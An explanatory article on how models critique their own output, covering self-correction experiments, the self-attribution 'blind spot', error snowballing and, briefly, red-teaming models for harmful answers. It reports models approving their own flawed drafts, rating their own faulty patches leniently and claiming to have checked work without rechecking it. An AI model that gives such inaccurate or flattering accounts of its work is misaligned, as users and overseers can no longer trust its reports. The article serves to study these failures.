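# Adversarial red-teaming of AI-generated text, and why a model struggles to critique its own output

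## What it means to red-team a text

Red-teaming a text means deliberately searching it for faults, such as false statements, arithmetic errors, invalid arguments and omissions. Editors, referees and opposing lawyers have long done this to human writing. Language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, now write more than people have time to check. The obvious remedy is to have a model do the checking, but a model rereading its own draft often misses mistakes, even ones it would catch in someone else's text.

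Suppose a user asks a model to explain a medical screening test. The model returns the paragraph below, and someone then changes one number in it.

> The test detects 90 percent of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who do not. One person in a hundred has the disease. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 90 percent chance of being ill, and should take a second test before any treatment.

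The original figure was 8 percent. Out of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy people, so 9 of the 108 positives are real. Researchers plant errors in much the same way. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a group of AI agents that write scientific papers, lists edits to a finished paper, such as changing "On digits" to "On both datasets". The claim then goes beyond the evidence, but the sentence reads as smoothly as before.

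When a user asks the model that wrote the paragraph to check it, the model receives the question, the paragraph and the request together, with the paragraph marked as its own. It may redo the sum and correct the figure, or it may reply that the explanation is clear and accurate, since the 90 percent near the end matches the 90 percent at the start and nothing on the surface looks wrong.

A writer could give the paragraph to a different model in a fresh conversation and ask it to find the most serious fault. A good attack counts people, as above. The 90 and the 10 percent describe different groups and add up to a hundred by coincidence, but a poor attack might object that they must describe the same group. A writer who acted on that objection would spoil a correct sentence.

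An epidemiologist would probably spot the error, because ignoring how rare a disease is is a textbook mistake. She might also point out that people who get tested because they have symptoms have a higher than one-in-a-hundred chance of being ill. The paragraph leaves that out, and omissions are hard to catch because there is no wrong sentence to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of models and two commercial review tools. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions.

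These checks involve three roles. The generator writes the draft. The critic looks for faults in it. The judge decides whether the draft, or an objection to it, is any good, for example by ruling that the head count is right and the complaint about the 90 and the 10 is wrong. One model can fill all three roles, and a person can be critic or judge.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Each model was trained on several tasks together: answering a question, judging whether an answer has a flaw, describing the flaw, rating whether a written criticism is valid and helpful, and revising the answer. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique says that the setting is a video game, and the revision puts the kingdom in Minecraft. Just answering "yes,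 something is wrong" would have been correct but of little use to anyone trying to fix the summary.

### Attacking a text and attacking a model

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the phrase "red team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy, and to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Defense set up red-team units to challenge the assumptions behind its plans.

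In AI the phrase more often means trying to provoke a model into harmful output. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early landmark from Anthropic, came with a public collection of 38,961 such attacks. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers of this kind and found that 66 report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as having worked. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the term's meaning fuzzy and extends it to provoking responses that are merely incorrect.

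Red-teaming a text means checking whether an existing answer is true and coherent, while red-teaming a model means choosing prompts in the hope of getting a bad answer. A model can refuse every dangerous request and still produce the 90 percent above. Red-teaming a text is closer to the older military sense of the term, which Majumdar and his co-authors describe as a critical-thinking exercise and think AI practice has largely lost.

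But both activities depend on a judge. When Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, the measured success rate of one attack on one model ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, depending on the evaluator. The number of faults found in a text can also vary with the judge.

### Why a model's own draft is a special case

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes how likely every possible next token is, given the text so far, and selects one to add. That text includes the model's own earlier words as well as the user's, so a mistake becomes part of the input for whatever follows.

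*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can justify a wrong answer with claims it recognises as false when asked separately. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrongly answered that 9677 is not a prime number and justified this with the factorisation 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. Asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. More than 95 percent of the time, the models in the study answered yes or no before giving an explanation, which then had to fit the answer. When the researchers asked each model about its own false supporting claims in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent.

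Those models are old, and the effect has since changed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many steps and rewrote the record of their earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Later steps became less accurate as the share of errors rose, and making the model larger did not help. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Most leading systems now work that way, so the influence of earlier text cannot fully explain why models review their own work leniently today.

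How a text is labeled also affects how a model critiques it. A conversation reaches the model as one long text, with special markers showing where each turn begins. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which every message has exactly one role: "user" for input from outside or "assistant" for the model's own earlier output. The model has no other memory of having written something, so an experimenter can move a sentence from one speaker to the other without changing its wording. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) did this with false claims. In ten of twelve settings, the models openly rejected the claim significantly more often when it was no longer labeled as their own reasoning.

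After a chat model learns to predict text in general, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of instructions and good responses. Training on human preferences usually follows. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people pick the better of two outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model is adjusted to score well with the reward model.

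*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this procedure rewards confidence, because raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to a hedged one that is accurate. The paper's argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how models review their drafts, but it gives a reason for caution when a model reports that it has checked its work and found it correct. Raters' preferences also shape that report, and a model can produce it whether or not it has rechecked anything.

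### Two numbers for every critic

The detection rate is the share of real flaws that a critic finds. A false objection is a reported flaw that doesn't exist. A useless critic can look excellent if it is judged only by its detection rate or only by its number of false objections. The table below uses a hypothetical set of 100 drafts, 20 of which have one flaw each. A critic gets credit for a flawed draft only when it names the actual flaw.

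| Critic | Flawed drafts caught (of 20) | Detection rate | Sound drafts with a false objection (of 80) | Share of objections that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | no objections |
| Objects to everything | 20 | 100% | 80 | 20% |
| Cautious | 14 | 70% | 4 | 78% |
| Eager | 18 | 90% | 32 | 36% |

The critic that approves everything is right about 80 drafts out of 100 and never raises a false objection. The eager critic catches four more flaws than the cautious one but raises 28 more false objections. Whether the eager critic is the better choice depends on how much harm a missed flaw does and on who has to read the objections. A critic's approval is limited evidence that a draft is sound. The cautious critic passes 82 drafts, 6 of them flawed, and its approval is even weaker evidence when a draft is too vague to be wrong.

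The last column also depends on how common flaws are. If a share *p* of drafts is flawed, the critic catches a share *d* of those and objects falsely to a share *f* of the sound ones, then the share of its objections that are real is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This is the calculation that the screening paragraph got wrong, applied to drafts instead of patients. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested twelve current models on checking medical physics calculations, half of which contained a planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7 percent of the errors with at most 4 percent false alarms. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna, shown only a colleague's final result, caught 95 percent of the errors but also objected to 12 percent of the correct results. At those rates, if only one calculation in a hundred were wrong, about 7 percent of its objections would be correct.

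The detection rate is easier to measure than the rate of false objections, because an experimenter who plants the errors knows where they are. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. But the best system made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of those that didn't match a planted error were right, so its rate of false objections is unknown. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured the two rates separately. It used 90 mistakes planted in 15 papers to measure detection, and had people check whether 316 objections to 60 published papers were real.

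A checker can do well on planted errors and still raise mostly false alarms on real papers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes an automatic checker for scientific papers that caught 67 of 68 planted citation and cross-reference errors with no false alarms. When the full set of checks ran on real papers, a model acting as judge reviewed 379 of its findings and rated 14 percent real, 60 percent false, and the rest uncertain. Most of the false ones came from a clumsy search for references by title, which the planted errors had not tested. Pushing a critic to look harder can also increase false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, found that instructions that raised detection also raised the number of valid citations flagged as wrong.

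Planted errors have their own bias, since they may be larger or cruder than the ones writers make. Most of Nusrat's were large. A rule that flagged any unusual-looking result, without any calculation, caught 37 percent of them.

### The assumption that checking is easier than writing

In 2022 and 2023, researchers hoped that models could improve their own drafts, because judging looks easier than writing. Saunders and colleagues gave the example that confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a model answer a harmful request, criticise its answer against a written principle and then rewrite it. The rewrites grew steadily less harmful over repeated rounds, even though the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model to write, criticise and revise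 answers on seven tasks, and reported average gains of about 20 percentage points. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9 to 93.1 percent, and in 94 percent of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) soon reported that self-correction failed on reasoning tasks more widely.

The assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it is partly true. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three versions of it in *The Future of Facts*. With facts, recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. With computation, a solution can be quicker to check than to find, as with a sudoku. With taste, a reader can admire prose that she could not write. They tested the first version by training eight open models on invented facts. The ability to verify a fact consistently appeared before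 the ability to produce it, and held up better under later training on other material. But when a fact was changed and the models were trained on the new version, they gave the new answer when asked and still accepted the old one as correct too. Such a model would approve an out-of-date draft that it would no longer write.

Many drafts can't be checked by a shortcut, as a finished sudoku can. The only way to check the 90 percent in the screening paragraph is to work out the right figure, so the checker has to redo the writer's work with a wrong answer already in view. Nusrat ran a small test of this with a radiotherapy calculation that needs a correction for distance. GPT-6 Luna included the correction in 17 of 20 of its own calculations, yet approved 16 of 20 worksheets that lacked it. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, included it in all 20 of its own calculations and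 caught the omission in all 20 worksheets, but accepted 6 of 20 wrong results when it saw only the final number. Nusrat chose this calculation after seeing models slip on it, so the counts show that checking can be harder than writing, but not how often.

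## Asking a model to correct its own answers

Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model revising its answer with no outside information about whether the answer was right. Asking a model to do this can make its answer worse as well as better. For example, a model that correctly wrote 8 percent in the screening paragraph may replace it with a wrong figure that looks more plausible, because 8 percent seems too low for a test that detects 90 percent of cases.

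### The 2023 experiment

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, measured the net effect of self-correction. The first prompt asked a question, the second told the model to review its answer and find problems, and the third asked for a new answer in light of those problems. The researchers then repeated the second and third prompts.

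They used three tests: GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems; CommonSenseQA, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge; and HotpotQA, questions that require combining several facts. GPT-3.5 answered all the questions: 1,319 from GSM8K, 1,221 from CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA. GPT-4 answered 200 from each of the first two tests and 100 from HotpotQA. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

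| Model | Test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | Revised with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

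When models revised their answers without the answer key, eleven of the twelve revised scores were lower than the first score and one was the same. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed one, the change was more often from right to wrong than the reverse. Scores on CommonSenseQA probably collapsed because the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so a request to find problems can push the model toward one of them.

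That request presupposes a fault, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings on two other models. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0 to 43.5 percent on GSM8K when told that its answer could be right or wrong, and to 58.0 when only asked to verify the answer and explain. With the second prompt, GPT-4 Turbo went from 91.5 to 91.0 percent, a difference of one question out of 200. The experiment is good evidence that revision did not help these models, but much weaker evidence that a neutral request harms a strong model.

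A model can revise its answer correctly even when its criticism of the original is wrong. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come. She has invited 16 people and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which counts them twice, and answered $18. On review, it identified its mistake as assuming 0.75 bags per invited guest, although that figure is given in the problem, and then gave the right answer, $24. A score based on final answers counts this as a correction, even though the criticism would mislead a person reading it.

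### Why the earlier gains vanished

Papers on two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had reported large improvements, including about 15 points on CommonSenseQA for RCI. Both methods used the correct answers to guide the revision. In the version that Huang and colleagues reproduced, a program compared the model's answer with the answer key before each round and ended the revision if they matched, so the model revised only wrong answers. The last column of the table shows the result.

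This rule requires an answer key, and anyone who has the key doesn't need the model. Under the rule, accuracy also can't fall, and even random guessing raises it. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had ruled out each answer marked wrong and picked at random among the rest, two more tries would have fixed half of its wrong answers. Its accuracy would have risen from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 percent it reached by "correcting" itself.

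Other gains came from weak first prompts. One of the Self-Refine tasks from Madaan and colleagues asked for a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say to include all of them. The feedback step then identified the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran this with GPT-3.5, revision raised coverage from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they added the word "all" to the first prompt, the model's first answer covered 81.8 percent, and revision lowered that to 75.1 percent.

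In 2024, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found at least one of these flaws in many of the studies that had reported success. They concluded that no major work had shown, in a fair comparison, a model improving its answers on general tasks using only its own feedback. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes another source of false gains in small and mid-sized models. Sometimes the revision only repairs the format of an answer, so that the grading program can read it.

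### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

A single accuracy figure hides the two things that revision does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separate them. Let *a* be the accuracy before revision, *k* the share of right answers that the model keeps, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

accuracy after revision = *ak* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and, when asked to correct its answers, keeps 90 percent of the right ones and fixes 30 percent of the wrong ones. It keeps 72 right answers and gains 6, so its score falls from 80 to 78. The score falls because the model started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, but fixes wrong answers at only three times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

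Revision raises accuracy only if the gains, (1 − *a*)*f*, exceed the losses, *a*(1 − *k*). This requires *a* to be below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *k*), which is 75 percent in this example. The same reviewing skill therefore helps a model on hard questions but hurts it on easy ones. With an answer key, *k* is 100 percent, so the threshold is also 100 percent and revision never lowers accuracy.

The formula explains why revision helped a small model but hurt GPT-4 Turbo in tests by Yang and colleagues. On GSM8K, revision raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 71.0 to 78.1 percent and lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6 to 92.1, even though GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers (96.8 percent, compared with 91.7). GPT-4 Turbo fixed 23.9 percent of its wrong answers. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy if it starts above about 88 percent, as GPT-4 Turbo's did.

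A prompt that gets a model to fix more of its wrong answers usually also makes it abandon more of its right ones. On average across three tests, Llama 3 8B kept 90.9 percent of its right answers and fixed 29.3 percent of its wrong ones when it was simply asked the question again. It kept 96.2 percent and fixed 14.6 percent with a prompt that encouraged confidence, and kept 67.8 percent and fixed 48.7 percent with one that encouraged criticism.

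The share of wrong answers a model fixes and the share of right answers it keeps mean little separately. Yang and colleagues trained an older model, Llama 2 7B, on examples in which a wrong answer is followed by the right one. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model then fixed 98.9 percent of its wrong answers but kept only 1.3 percent of its right ones. It had learned to flip nearly every answer, and its accuracy fell from 58.8 to 41.5 percent. When the training examples also included first answers that were already right, revision raised accuracy from 62.4 to 74.0 percent.

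### When revision does help

That mixture is an example of dedicated training, one of the conditions under which Kamoi and colleagues found that revision works. Most of the trained systems they surveyed needed a lot of data, often more than 100,000 examples of feedback. More recently, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reported that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task. A later section covers models trained to grade their own proofs.

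Revision also works with reliable feedback from outside. A model can run its program and read the error message, or send a proof to software that checks each step. Kamoi and colleagues identify discovering the error as the hard part, and here the model only has to respond to it. They also warn that if a model may use a search engine only while revising, the improvement may come from the search, which could have helped the first answer just as much.

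Another model can supply the outside feedback. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small open models solve each mathematics problem four times. When the answers differed, a checker examined the competing solutions and could overrule the majority. Models that checked their own solutions scored 2.2 to 3.3 points below a plain majority vote across three tests. When gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model, checked the same solutions with the same instructions, the scores were 3.5 to 5.9 points above the majority vote.

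The small models' approval gave almost no information about whether a solution was right. On GSM8K, they were only 1.6 times as likely to approve a right solution as a wrong one, compared with 47.5 times for the larger model. They made these errors even though they had found the relevant facts. In one problem, a girl earns $4 for each lawn-mowing after the first four. A small model copied that condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

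The larger checker was both more capable and a different model, and Agrawal and colleagues can't say which mattered more. Some evidence suggests that using a different model matters. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's errors were. Telling a model who wrote an error has a separate effect, which the next section covers.

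The remaining condition is that answers are easy to check. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of listing politicians born in New York, where checking each name separately is easier for a model than producing a correct list. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tests this condition on newer models. One of its tests asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. These are easy to check, like a finished sudoku. The paper compares this test with BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table gives a selection of the results as percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts of changed answers.

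| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logical formulas | 75.6 | 93.6 | 100 | 74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 62 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Logical formulas | 97.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0 | 85.1 | 97 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 13.5 | 20.0 | 37 | 17 |

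Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, lost none of its right answers on the formulas but more than a third on BBEH. The same model can thus be excellent or useless at reviewing its own work, depending on whether it has a definite check to perform. In the last row, DeepSeek V3.1 lost most of its right answers and still improved overall, because it had so few to begin with. That looks more like guessing again than correction.

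Most drafts that people want checked are more like BBEH than the formulas. Stav and colleagues did not test summaries or long prose, which often have no clear right answer.

### What reasoning models do with their own mistakes

The models in the 2023 experiment wrote fairly short solutions and reviewed them only when prompted. Models that reason at length before answering often review their work along the way. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested whether models can recover from an error without being asked to look for one. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A different model then planted an error in that text, such as a shifted decimal point or a swapped operator, and the original model continued the solution as if it had written all of the altered text itself.

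In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the planted text gave 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, then noted that the problem gives 1.2 and changed the rate to $12. Across GSM8K, though, its accuracy fell from 96.4 percent without a planted error to 43.1 percent with one. Command R7B, the smallest model, fell from 88.0 to 10.8 percent. DeepSeek's R1, which its developer had trained to reason at length, fell only from 96.4 to 89.3 percent. Silver and colleagues concluded that models may correct themselves more often than researchers had believed, but cautioned that planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

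In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the reasoning of three smaller versions of R1. On 55 to 78 percent of the GSM8K problems, the reasoning ended in a wrong result but the model still gave the right final answer, usually without mentioning a mistake. Without planted errors, this happened on at most 1.9 percent of problems.

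That last figure makes recovery look rarer than it is, because most unaltered reasoning had no error to recover from. When the reasoning did go wrong, the models in the study, which included a small Qwen model, recovered in 0 to 11 percent of cases. The gap is still large, but part of it comes from the choice of problems. Researchers plant errors mostly in problems the model can solve, whereas its natural errors occur mostly in problems it can't. A model that misses its own error may not know how to do the problem, in which case rereading won't help.

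A model's visible checking is also poor evidence that it has found anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where the model reached a possible answer. More than 90 percent of the later reflections left the answer unchanged. The text after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the total and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Unlike the revisions of 2023, these reflections helped on balance, but they took considerable computation.

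In results from late 2026, whether self-correction raises accuracy still depends on how many wrong answers the model fixes and how many right ones it spoils. In *AhaPro* (2026), a test built on picture puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of its 101 wrong initial answers and changed 6 of its 101 right ones to wrong ones, for a net gain of 8.4 points. A model that started at 90 percent accuracy and changed its answers at the same rates would have lost about 3 points.

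*SIRIS* (2026) asked thirteen models whether recommendations based on a faulty simulator were still valid, and then had them review their choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices but changed 10 right ones to wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong, so its judgment score rose by only one point. The newer GPT-6 Astra was already good at rejecting invalid recommendations, and it improved mainly by restoring valid ones it had rejected the first time.

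## The same error in the model's words and in the user's

A model may approve its own faulty draft because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the error, or because it doesn't apply that knowledge to its own words. Experiments on intrinsic self-correction can't distinguish these explanations because the model reviews only its own answers. Tsui (2025) distinguished them in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same error in the user's message and in the model's reply.

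### One error, two speakers

The simplest item is a wrong sum. In one version, the user writes "What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3." In the other, the user writes only the question, and Tsui supplies "The answer is 3." as the start of the model's reply. Tsui leaves out the marker that would end the reply, so the model continues as though it had written those words. The user doesn't ask for a check in either version. The model succeeds if it arrives at 2. If it corrects the user's error but not its own, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge about the sum.

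The benchmark has three sets of items. SCLI5 ("Self-correct Like I am 5") contains 286 very easy questions, such as which letter comes after A. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 school word problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote the correct solution to each one so that a single mistake led to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC contains 448 harder problems with wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 had produced on its own.

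Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn).

Suppose a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's turn and 28 of the same 100 in its own. It corrects 52 fewer errors in its own turn, so the blind spot is 52/80, or 65 percent (equivalently, 1 − 0.28/0.80).

Tsui tested fourteen open models from 2024 and 2025 that answer without first reasoning at length. Their average blind spot was 64.5 percent. The table gives their average accuracy in percent, and the last column gives their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

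| Test | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Results vary widely between models. On SCLI5, two Qwen3 models corrected 0.4 percent of the errors in their own turn, while Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 percent. Two closed models from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5 and 41.4 percent, smaller than the average open model's. But even Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7 percent of the SCLI5 errors in the user's turn and only 42.7 percent in its own. The effect also appears outside arithmetic. In puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 93.1 percent of the errors in the user's turn and 12.7 percent in its own.

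The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when the gap between the two correction rates is not. On PRM800K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18.1 percent of the errors in the user's turn and 2.0 percent of those in its own. That is a blind spot of 89 percent, but the bigger problem is that the model can't fix most of these errors in either turn.

### Possible causes

Tsui's main explanation is the training data. The people who write or choose example replies for chat models prefer polished answers, so a model sees few replies that contain a mistake and then correct it.

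To test this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections. Its average blind spot fell from about 90 percent to about 22 percent, a 76.0 percent reduction. More than 98 percent of the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on the mathematical tests, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting rather than new mathematics. On GSM8K-SC, it went from fixing 1.9 percent of the errors in its own turn to fixing 36.3 percent. But part of the reduction in the blind spot came from the model getting worse at fixing errors in the user's turn, where its rate fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent.

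Reasoning models fit the same explanation. Their training typically rewards a right final answer however it was reached, so a reply that makes an error and then corrects it also earns the reward. Tsui found that these models' blind spots were small and sometimes negative. Qwen3 32B corrected an average of 4.5 percent of the errors in its own turn when it answered directly and 89.4 percent when it reasoned first. Most leading systems now reason before answering, so the 64.5 percent figure describes older models and fast modes better than it describes today's leading systems.

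A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. In two small models, Tsui also found a direction in the activations that tracks whether text belongs to the user or to the model. Tsui pushed the activations along this direction, toward the user's side, while the model processed an error in its own turn, without changing the text. On GSM8K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B's correction rate rose from 1.9 to 31.4 percent. An equally strong push in a random direction gave 2.8 percent, and a push in the opposite direction gave 0.1 percent. At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes began a new reply before correcting the error, as if its earlier words had become a message from the user.

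This is good evidence that the model's representation of who is speaking affects whether it corrects an error. But the push closed only about half the gap to the 65.2 percent Llama reached when the errors were in the user's turn.

Adding "Wait" after the error worked better, cutting the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Tsui calls these words correction markers, and reasoning models often produce them unprompted. Microsoft's phi-4-reasoning-plus began 86.1 percent of its continuations on SCLI5 with "Wait". The word barely moved the activations along the role direction, so it seems to work in some other way. Models may have learned from ordinary text that "wait" tends to come before a second thought.

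Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often adding "Wait" would turn a right answer into a wrong one. It therefore can't show whether adding the word to every draft would be a good idea.

### How one mistake leads to more

A mistake also affects the text that comes after it. After GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 isn't prime, it gave a false factorisation to support the claim. Zhang and colleagues called this snowballing. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers. But in about 95 percent of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission of error and then the right solution. Tsui's training examples later followed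 much the same pattern.

A milder form of snowballing persists in models that reason at length. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven such models difficult problems, each with a wrong draft solution, and told them to verify the draft before solving the problem. The open models' accuracy was often 10 to 20 points lower than without a draft. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9 to 18.8 percent. Stronger models lost less. GPT-5 fell from 87.5 to 81.7 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2 to 90.4.

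Telling the model in the prompt that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Even when models correctly rejected a draft, their new solutions were generally closer to it in structure than solutions written without seeing the draft. The drafts were in the prompt, not the model's own reply, so a wrong draft can mislead a model even when it comes from someone else.

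### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui's main results all come from errors that someone else inserted. They show that when a model is able to fix an error, it matters whether the error is in the model's words or the user's. They don't show how often this is true of errors the model makes itself.

To test this, Tsui collected wrong answers that three small models had given on their own, then showed each model its own errors as the user's text. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these errors, depending on the model and the source of the questions. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B's results on different kinds of error, all in the user's turn.

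| Error in the user's turn | Corrected by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Error planted in a very easy question (SCLI5) | 79.7% |
| Error planted in a word problem (GSM8K-SC) | 65.2% |
| Real error by GPT-4 (PRM800K-SC) | 18.1% |
| Llama's own errors in mathematics, first collection | 9.9% |
| Llama's own errors in mathematics, second collection | 4.3% |

The questions also get harder, which explains some of the decline. But when Tsui left out the olympiad-level problems from the first collection, the figure rose only from 9.9 to 12.4 percent. A more basic reason is that a model often can't solve the problems on which it makes its own errors, and changing who states the error doesn't help with that.

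Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound, because a model may know how to fix an error and still fail to do so on a given attempt. So the model could catch at least 4.3 to 10.8 percent of the errors. But if Llama made 100 mistakes in a draft and a user pasted them all into new messages to have them checked, about 90 or more would remain. Planted errors therefore probably overstate how much a change of speaker helps.

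Larger models may do better, but Tsui did not test them on their own errors in this way. GPT-4 recognised most of its own false claims in a new session, but Zhang and colleagues had first located the false claim in each answer and asked a short question about it alone. Tsui's models saw the whole wrong answer and had to find the error themselves.

### Authorship or position in the conversation

Tsui's two versions differ in more than the speaker. The model starts a new reply when the error is in the user's turn, but has to interrupt its own reply when the error is in the model's turn. The blind spot could come from treating the error as its own, from being in mid-reply, or from both. Tsui also didn't test whether it matters who actually wrote the planted errors, since none came from the model under test.

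Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied these separately in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The project's own tests determined which patches worked. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, was 0.99 when the model rated a patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous reply, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. AUROC fell mostly because the models rated faulty patches higher.

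When the patch came from a different model, the score stayed at 0.99 even if the patch appeared as the rater's own earlier turn, so the placement did almost no harm in this experiment. In a related test on insecure code, telling the model that it had written a patch also made little difference, typically less than half a point out of 10. The models were lenient mainly toward code that they had written and that appeared as their own turn. The pattern was less clear in a test about risky computer actions, where ratings shifted even though the models hadn't generated the actions.

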